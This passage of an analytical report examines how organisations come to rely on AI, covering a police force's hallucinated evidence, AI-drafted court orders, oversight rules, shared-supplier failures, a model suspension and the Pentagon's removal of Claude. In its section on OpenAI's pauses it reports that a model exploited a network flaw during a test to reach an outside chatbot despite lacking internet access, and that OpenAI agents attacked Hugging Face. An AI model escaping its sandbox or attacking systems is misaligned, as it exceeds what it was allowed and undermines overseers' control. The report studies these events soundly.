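On 1 December Guildford told the MPs that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping", and denied that an AI search was responsible. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google. One of Cooke's interviewees told the inspectors it was "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter of 12 January, apologised and said he had honestly believed what his staff told him. He retired that month.

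A list of the force's approved software would probably have included Copilot, but could not have shown that anyone had used it for this report. At an ethics panel on 17 September 2025, an assistant chief constable said that the force had already written a policy on access to Copilot and its permitted uses, according to minutes found by the Jewish newspaper The JC. Office-based support staff were to have the tool. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that its use for the report was unauthorised and that Guildford did not hear of it at first. Others in the force knew by 6 January, five weeks after the committee first asked Guildford about AI, which is why the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

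The police were careless enough with their sources that they could have been badly wrong even without Copilot. The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the police first presented it eight days later. The false claims about Amsterdam could have contributed, since Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind on 16 October. But he mainly blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Reliable Dutch reports were available, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the written report.

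The case also does not show that the force depended on Copilot. The acting chief constable suspended it in January "until further notice", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that it was still off on 5 March, so the force could evidently do without it for more than a month. But when Parliament asked whether staff had used AI for one important document, the force's chief could not find out. This is worrying because he would have had little chance of knowing which of their tasks had come to need it.

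The Independent Office for Police Conduct announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### Signatures and the withdrawn court orders

The MP Valerie Vaz asked the Home Secretary who was the most senior officer to have reviewed all the evidence and signed off the decision. According to Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, the reply was that the chief constable made the final decision on the force's recommendation. This establishes who was responsible but not who, if anyone, had checked the evidence, because a signature shows only that someone with authority approved a document's release.

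The same gap appeared in two American courts in the summer of 2025. On 30 June, Judge Neals's chambers published an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. A law student interning there had used ChatGPT for the legal research, without permission and without telling anyone. The judge had banned generative AI only verbally, and the student's law school also had a strict policy against it. Defence lawyers pointed out apparent mistakes on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

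On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant". The order cited an appeal ruling that does not exist, quoted invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people, according to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert. The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

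Each judge wrote that his chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, but that in this one case an early draft had gone out by mistake. The two letters, dated a day apart, give this explanation in nearly identical words, so they may not be independent accounts. Neither says whether the judge read the draft himself. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) noted that the cases raised questions about how closely judges check what they issue in their own names.

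Senator Chuck Grassley, who had demanded the explanations, argued that blaming staff was no excuse because "judges' names go on their orders" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). He is right that judges are responsible for their orders, but the court record doesn't show whether a judge studied an order for a week or issued it without any checks.

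Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently, and staff to attach printed copies of every case the draft cites. An attached copy shows that somebody looked the case up, but not that anyone read it. Neals has strengthened his review process and put his AI ban in writing, though the written ban alone would do little to expose an intern who ignored it.

Wingate called the mistakes "clerical", meaning that his chambers had failed to confirm certain facts but that the core legal reasoning was sound. An appeals court did not accept this. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the court set aside a later injunction in the same case and gave the case to another judge.

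### Departures from procedure

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can drift from its own standards without noticing. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, and people came to expect it. Then a seal failed on a cold morning and seven astronauts died. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly believed they were following the rules.

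Suppose the procedure requires a planner to check every step of an AI-drafted plan, but on a busy day she checks only the switches closest to the repair crew. Nothing goes wrong, so she does it again, and her colleagues start doing the same. A year later the partial check is normal, and on the next busy day somebody shortens it further. The organisation's records may not show the change, because the manual still requires a full check and every plan is still signed.

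A better AI system makes this drift more likely, because shortcuts take longer to cause harm. If one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a desk that handles 60 a day will receive one about every 17 working days on average. If the rate falls to one in 10,000, the average gap is 167 working days, or about eight months. By then the planners have a long record of safe work, so they may see little reason to go back to full checks and may have lost the habit of doing them.

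Some of what Cooke found in Birmingham fits this pattern. Officers wrote up important matters long after the event, and one disposed of his handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police after turning them into an email. But Cooke did not trace how these practices began, so his findings don't show that they became normal in the way Vaughan describes. The judges present their missed reviews as isolated accidents. Testing that would require knowing how many earlier drafts skipped review and happened to be correct, and neither letter includes that number.

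If managers openly decide to drop a check that rarely finds anything, they can also plan what to do if the system gets worse. They can't do that when the check has stopped in practice but is still in the manual.

### Rules that require human oversight

Governments often respond to such problems by requiring a person to oversee the AI. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these rules can make matters worse. The rules assume that people can spot a system's errors and override it when they should, but much of the evidence, including the experiments on reviewers described earlier, suggests that people do this unreliably. The promise of oversight makes a faulty or unsuitable system look acceptable, so an agency adopts it. If the system causes harm, the agency or its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the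 error.

Green argues that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification.

Interim guidance from the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) is an example of the kind of rule Green has in mind. It went to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, shortly after the two faulty rulings came to light. The guidance advises against handing core judicial functions to AI, recommends that users independently verify everything the AI produces, and leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. This is sensible advice, but Green would want evidence that busy clerks will follow it.

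Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used to decide on benefits, assist courts or keep water and electricity supplies safe. Purely military systems are exempt. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

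The EU has passed an amendment postponing these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 covers formal control and part of effective control. The head of the planning desk could have a stop button, thorough training and full authority to press it, and still lose most of the day's plans by pressing it. The article does not require an organisation to show that it could carry on without the system. It also does little about undeclared use, because an organisation cannot assign someone to oversee a chatbot it doesn't know is being used.

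Defenders of human oversight reply that it can work if people have enough time, training and authority. Some evidence for this comes from Allegheny County, where child-protection screeners overrode many of the wrong risk scores, though by no means all. The AI Act provides for training and authority but sets no minimum time per case, and time is often what managers cut first. Even with more training, the grid company's planners would not have time to check every plan in full.

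Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to. His proposal would allow oversight wherever an agency can show that it works, and his critics have named the conditions under which it might. A test with planted errors, run under normal workloads, would be much better evidence than a training certificate.

### Cases that never come to light

All three failures became public because outsiders had a reason to check the documents. Journalists compared the police report with Dutch sources, and opposing lawyers read the court orders closely. The documents also contained false statements that anyone could look up, such as a reference to a match that never took place. If an AI summary omits a claimant's psychiatric report, there is no false statement to look up, and the claimant may never learn why the appeal failed.

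These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI causes errors in official work. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to 502 randomly selected federal judges in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). That is at least 67 judges in this sample alone, compared with two known to have withdrawn rulings in 2025. Most of the others may have used AI without harm, or some of their rulings may contain unnoticed mistakes. Nearly four in five judges did not reply, and they may use AI more or less than those who did.

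Dechert adds the case of an Oklahoma state judge, who admitted that he used ChatGPT for research and that one of his orders cited two cases that do not exist. The firm calls these incidents a trend and may be right, but a handful of cases that came to light because they went wrong can't establish one. Official statistics don't establish one either. The Administrative Office of the US Courts acknowledged in October 2025 that it does not systematically track nationally what action judges take over suspected AI errors in filings by lawyers and litigants.

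Researchers could estimate the error rate by drawing a random sample of rulings, checking every citation and asking each judge's chambers whether it had used AI. To measure dependence, they would also need to know how many rulings the same chambers could issue on time without AI.

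## Shared suppliers and failures that reach many organisations at once

Even an organisation with perfect records of its own AI use would not know how many others rely on the same supplier. This matters most where organisations expect to help one another. A water company that loses its planning software can borrow staff from a neighbouring company, but not if that company has lost the same software at the same time.

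### Suppliers behind the supplier

Suppose a grid company buys planning software from one firm, a water company buys an alarm system from another, and a council buys case-management software from a third. All three products send their text to the same language model in the same data centres. Each contract names a different software firm, so the buyers' supplier lists do not overlap. The grid company may even buy a backup product without learning that it uses the same model.

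The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and the applications people use. A bank may deal only with the firm that sells the application. The board says that banks have little ability to monitor the AI firms further back in the chain, which makes dependence on them one of the hardest risks to assess.

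Each party knows only part of how much organisations depend on a shared model. The council knows which jobs it gives the software, but not who else uses the model. The model's supplier can count its accounts, but one account may belong to a contractor that serves 50 hospitals, and the supplier may not know which of the hospitals' tasks would stop without the model. The contractor knows only its own customers. Corsaro argues in HSToday that AI systems in infrastructure are connected across sectors and vendors, and that operators rarely document the resulting dependencies. She gives no figures, and any would be hard to produce without asking all the parties.

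### Outages, altered models, shared errors and orders to stop

An outage stops the service for everyone who uses it. Staff usually notice within minutes and can switch to a fallback if they have one.

A silent change in a model's behaviour is harder to spot. The supplier can update the model, or the filters around it, without changing the product's name. Suppose 30 councils each use the same model to summarise 200 benefit appeals a month, and after an update it leaves out something important in one case in 100. Each council would have about two bad summaries a month, which would look like ordinary slips. There would be about 60 across all the councils, but nobody would be looking at them together.

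Models used by different organisations can share an error even if no update introduced it. For example, two neighbouring grid companies might use forecasting models trained on the same run of mild winters. When a cold snap arrives, both models underestimate demand. Each company had planned to buy power from the other in a shortage, but neither has any to spare. A second model is also a poor check on the first if both learned from the same data. The Financial Stability Board warns that banks using similar models could all react to events in the same way and make a market crisis worse, though it says there is still little empirical evidence that AI has affected markets in this way.

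A supplier or a government can also decide to stop a working service. Engineers can't repair that kind of outage, and it may last as long as a negotiation or a court case.

### The arithmetic of common causes

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several systems assumed to fail separately. Even a small chance of such a failure can cancel most of the benefit of a backup.

Suppose an office has two AI systems, and each is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year.

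Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared data centre. Both systems are then down from this cause 0.1 percent of the time. Each system also fails on its own 0.9 percent of the time, and these separate failures coincide 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008 percent, of the time. In total, both systems are down about 0.11 percent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, almost 11 times as long as before.

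| Arrangement | Share of time with no system working | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems, no shared cause | 0.010% | 53 minutes |
| Two systems, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| The same two, with half as many separate failures | 0.102% | 8.9 hours |
| Three systems, all exposed to the shared cause | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |

Better software and a third system barely help, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the shared cause. Moving one of the two original systems to another company's data centre would help far more. But the office has to know that the two systems share a data centre, which it can easily miss if it bought them from different firms.

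The figure of a tenth is only an illustration. To estimate the real share, an office would need to know when and why each system had failed.

### CrowdStrike and the cloud outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. It made the company's software look for a 21st input value where there were only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. It disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations that had bought the software separately and were otherwise unconnected.

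Three large failures followed in the autumn of 2025. On 20 October a fault in Amazon's automated system for managing internet addresses disrupted its cloud services in Northern Virginia, and customers of several British banks lost access to online services. On 29 October Microsoft's Azure cloud had an outage. On 18 November a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users, so an office that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

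These events show that one technical fault can stop work in many places at once, and that organisations discover some of their shared suppliers only when those suppliers fail. They provide much less evidence about AI. None of the faults was an AI system's mistaken judgement. Cloudflare's involved a machine-learning model that detects automated traffic, but the software crashed because a file meant for the model was too large. The failures were also easy to see, unlike those of a model that keeps producing fluent summaries but leaves out things it should include. Counts of crashed computers also do not show how many organisations could have carried on by hand.

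A working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, cited by the Financial Stability Board, comes closer to measuring reliance on AI. It found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Enough investors evidently used ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data, which is evidence that they relied on it but not that they depended on it.

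A cloud outage can also disable the fallback. If the grid company stores its network diagrams in the same cloud as its AI system, an outage that stops the system may also make planners lose access to the diagrams they need to write plans by hand.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). According to Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Fortune, 2026), the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off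 both models for everyone, including American customers (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Access to Mythos still depended on the user's location. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad.

Many users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the DEV Community website, a developer claimed to have moved work to Opus without any projects stalling. This is weak evidence, especially as the developer also claimed to have used Fable for six days before the shutdown, even though the shutdown came three days after Fable's release. The software company Cosmic told its customers, in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, that workflows moved automatically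 to Opus had stayed there after Fable returned unless the customer switched them back. Some offices may have gone on using the older model without realising it.

Other reactions were more alarmed. Ashish Tandon, head of the Indian security firm Indusface, said that a technology people "ran in production was revoked inside ninety minutes", according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model (quoted in CXM, 2026). Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research non-profit, warned in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that necessary services could stop "at the whim of the American government".

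Kadhim is right that a government can withdraw a model without notice, because this one did. But the suspension is a poor test of how much harm a withdrawal would cause. Fable had been available to customers, including any hospitals piloting it, for only three days, too short a time for them to cut staff or forget how to work without it. Users also still had a close substitute from the same supplier. The Pentagon had a harder task earlier in the year, when it had to remove every Claude model.

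The outcome could have been worse if the government had treated all suppliers alike. It was concerned about a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards to find flaws in software. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the government could have used the same reasoning to issue orders against several suppliers at once, and switching between them would not have helped. Observers could not tell whether other suppliers were also at risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Kahn quotes, did not know whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery".

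European politicians responded by calling for more independence from American models. A European Commission spokesman said the suspension underlined the need for technological sovereignty, according to *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. A European supplier would protect hospitals in Europe from an American export order, but they would still be exposed to a common-cause failure if they all chose the same supplier.

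### What came back

The restored Fable behaved slightly differently from the old one. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it notifies users when this happens, but *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the consultancy Forrester, listed "silent model downgrades" among the model's drawbacks at launch. Both could be true, because a programmer at a screen may see the notice, while a manager who receives a finished report from an automated process may not.

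During the suspension, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to choose a substitute model for each task themselves rather than leave the choice to Anthropic. They were to pause any task for which lower quality, different safety behaviour or a different way of using tools would be unacceptable. Gartner also recommended listing every affected process and ranking them by how critical they were, how much the AI did by itself and how easily people could reverse its actions. This is good advice, but a company can follow it only if it knows where it uses the model.

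Contractors will make it harder to tell which organisations rely on the same AI model. Anthropic has announced that DXC, one of the world's largest IT services companies, plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Tata Consultancy Services also plans to build products with Claude for clients in healthcare and the public sector. The clients may well know which model they are getting, but their customers and the organisations that rely on them may not.

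Less than a week after Fable's return, Anthropic was about to restrict it again, for commercial reasons. It planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it through credits. It postponed the change until 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). For a small organisation with a fixed budget, a change in price could end access just as a government order could.

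### OpenAI's pauses

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and other work in which they used tools. One of the models had exploited a flaw in the network settings during a test to get answers from an outside chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access (The Korea Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Because agents rely on tools, the pause could in principle have stopped customers' agents too.

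*OpenAI Hits Pause* (2026), from the technology blog Digital Matters, reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra while releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. There is no good evidence that the cancellation disrupted organisations that rely on OpenAI. Customers waiting for Astra lost a planned upgrade, but not a service they already used.

OpenAI's earlier pauses, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, also seem not to have disrupted service for customers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August. The technology site tbreak reported that OpenAI's data centres in the United Arab Emirates kept serving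 customers during that pause.

Even so, the September incident is a warning to users of OpenAI's most capable models. If the company found a similar fault in a model that many organisations already used, the safest course might be to stop the model for all of them. That decision would be harder the more organisations depended on the model.

### What financial regulators know

Banking has useful data on supplier concentration because regulators already monitor banks' outside suppliers. The Financial Stability Board considers the surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority among the richest public sources. They found that outside firms had implemented 33 percent of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. When financial firms named their main model providers, 44 percent of their answers were one of the top three, up from 18 percent in 2022.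 The top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use.

These figures show growing concentration, but the 44 percent is a share of names and does not measure how much work each model does. The figures do not show dependence either. British firms rated only about 16 percent of the systems implemented by outside firms as highly important to them, or about 5 percent of all their AI uses. The board also found that banks seemed to be making limited use of generative AI in critical functions.

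However, the firms assign the importance ratings themselves, and a rating that is right for one firm may not reflect the harm when many firms lose the same system at once. A bank might reasonably rate an AI system for sorting customers' messages as minor because its staff could cope without it for a day. If 20 banks lost that system together, customers could not simply turn to another bank, and the temporary workers each bank was counting on might already be busy elsewhere.

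Regulators have not closed this gap. Early in 2025 the board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI use, but they defined AI differently, and most of the reporting was voluntary for firms. Only a few asked how critical an AI service was. There was "not much evidence" that any had studied in depth how easily banks could replace such a service, and their surveys generally left out the AI suppliers themselves. The board suggests that authorities count the critical services that depend on a single supplier and estimate how long it would take to switch to another.

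The gap matters for public services too, because power companies, hospitals and councils may use the same suppliers as banks. Even if every bank gave a financial regulator complete and accurate answers, the regulator still wouldn't know how much other organisations depend on those suppliers.

### Whether large suppliers are safer

One good argument for concentration is that a large supplier can afford engineers on duty all night, spare data centres and security specialists that a small firm cannot. Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before release. The Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced suppliers can make banks more resilient, and warns that using too many suppliers makes systems harder to manage. It adds that, for many banks, the practical choice is between the leading models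 and no generative AI at all.

Suppose 100 councils each use a different small supplier, and each supplier fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each council loses about 88 hours of service a year. If they all move to one large supplier that fails 0.2 percent of the time, each loses less than 18 hours, so it would be sensible for any council to switch.

But with the small suppliers, typically one council is down at any moment and the other 99 can help. Ten or more would be down at once for only about two seconds a year on average. With the large supplier, all 100 are down together for nearly 18 hours a year, and none can help the others. If councils can work by hand for a day, or the work can wait, the large supplier is clearly the better choice. If lives depend on the service and each council's emergency plan relies on help from its neighbours, the small suppliers may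 be safer despite failing five times as often.

The small suppliers keep this advantage only if they are independent of one another. If a hundred small firms all resell the same model, each will still have its own breakdowns, and a fault in the model could also affect all of them at once, as a fault at a large supplier would. A council trying to spread its risk should ask each vendor which model and which cloud it uses, and whether it can switch to others.

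Councils can reduce the danger and still have a large supplier's reliability. The supplier can send each update to a few customers first and wait before sending it to the rest, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its 2024 failure. Councils can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained model, and keep it on their own computers. It would still work during a supplier's outage, but councils that kept the same model would share its errors.

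No single council has much reason to choose a less reliable supplier for the sake of variety, because it would suffer the extra breakdowns itself while the other 99 shared the benefit. A national regulator could require some variety in the most critical services, but it would first need to know which services those are and which suppliers they depend on.

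## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 February the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and on 5 October it announced that it had stopped. This is the best publicly documented case of an organisation withdrawing an AI system from important work, although most of the people who described it had a stake in the outcome.

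### The only model on classified networks

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. More than a year later, Claude was still the only model on classified systems, where it was deployed through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

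Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software, summarised large amounts of information and had no connection to weapons. Analysts used it in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data. Many Pentagon developers also wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a March report in Military Times.

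The Pentagon's leaders seem to have noticed how much they relied on Claude only in January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude's developer, Anthropic, asked Palantir whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic says the question was routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March that he had wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task during the next such raid. He raised this with Pete Hegseth, who heads the department. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’ when defense leaders realized how*, quotes him as saying it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" that they were potentially so dependent on one provider with no alternative.

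Michael told this story a week after the ban, when the danger of depending on Anthropic was part of his case for breaking with it, so he had reason to make the discovery sound alarming. But the department later ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, which suggests that it had no complete list of its own. It is also believable that, as Michael said, Claude had become "deeply embedded" because rival companies had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside their customers.

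### The dispute over limits on use

The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that court-released emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, show that the fight was over such limits, not access to the model.

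Amodei argued that large-scale surveillance threatens civil liberties and that today's models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. He offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

The Pentagon mainly objected to Anthropic deciding how the military could use Claude. A senior official told CNN that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*). Officials also told Axios that they could not argue with Anthropic over individual uses before or after each operation. Michael claimed that the policy preferences Anthropic trains into the model could leave troops with ineffective weapons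 and body armour.

The two sides disagree about how wide the limits were. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to the website Freedom Bunker. Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. They are also hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in Maven, where it had been helping analysts identify potential targets.

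Both sides had a reasonable point. A commander cannot plan around a tool that might refuse a task halfway through an operation, and a company that thinks its model is unsafe for some use has good reason to forbid that use. The Pentagon's worry was serious mainly because it had no second model that it could have switched to with little disruption after a refusal.

The Pentagon still faced suppliers' conditions after it replaced Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon as Anthropic is designated* (2026). Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the department's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. In July the company said its contracts prohibited mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated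 decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits look very similar to those the Pentagon had rejected, although the two companies' contracts could differ in their exact wording and in who decides whether a use breaks the limits.

### The deadline and the designation

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation in the first week of March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) calls this step unprecedented.

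The scope of the ban was unclear at first. Hegseth had written on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei replied that the formal letter barred contractors only from using Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers read it the same way. Under this reading, a contractor could keep using Claude in work for other customers, provided it could tell which of its work was for the Pentagon.

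A week before the ban, an official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (Fortune, 2026). The same official promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing the department's hand, so the remark was partly a threat. It is still better evidence that Claude would be hard to remove than a similar complaint from a contractor would be, because the official was admitting a weakness on the Pentagon's own side.

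The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran, which an expert quoted in Military Times called "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued it. This continued use shows that Claude was useful and that no replacement was ready, but not that operations would have failed without it. The six-month phase-out allowed staff to keep using Claude, and they had little reason to stop before the deadline during a war.

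### What the Pentagon had to replace

Scientific American reported that changing the model itself takes only minutes. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models".

The new model then has to pass security reviews before anyone can use it on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor said it could take months. Lauren Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

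Engineers also have to rebuild the tools they built around the old model. Maven contained prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Claude Code, and one source told Military Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Michael acknowledged the difficulty in March, saying that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk, Citing Policy Conflicts Over Military*.

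The staff, who have learned where the old model tends to go wrong, have to adjust last. Kahn, who studies automation bias, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn. None of the later accounts mentions whether more errors got through during the change.

In the meantime, an official told Military Times, staff had in some cases gone back to doing tasks such as querying large datasets by hand, with tools like Microsoft Excel. A second official said that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code but should not rely on a single tool.

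Others put off the change. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" it because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. It was a reasonable bet, since the administration still did not fully agree about Anthropic in September, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Trump also met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced it had finished removing Claude.

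Because of these delays, the time the removal took is a poor measure of how hard it was. An organisation whose staff wanted to leave a supplier might do so faster, while one with less money than the Pentagon, and without several large AI companies competing for its business, might need longer.

### The replacements

Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. Nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had gone from one potential supplier of classified AI to several.

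By then the Pentagon was already comparing models. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a trial that began in early March, three days after Hegseth's declaration. Twenty-five "power users" from five military commands around the world, who already used the department's AI tools heavily, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. The Pentagon wanted to learn which models they preferred and which best supported military operations.

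A senior defence official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that users got better results when they adapted the prompt to the model. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's models, but they resisted the alternatives less than the department had feared. The official declined to give measurements or rankings.

This is thin evidence that the replacements were as good. Twenty-five people across five commands is an average of five in each, and heavy users of AI are probably better than most at getting a new model to work. They also tried the models on a separate platform rather than on Maven, where Claude had been hardest to remove. The official described no comparison with people working without any model, so even the full results might not show how much the analysts needed AI.

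Most of the Pentagon's staff probably noticed little when the department dropped Claude. DefenseScoop reports that the dispute had derailed a plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified portal. The portal offered only Gemini until the end of August, according to Fortune (2026), so its users lost nothing there.

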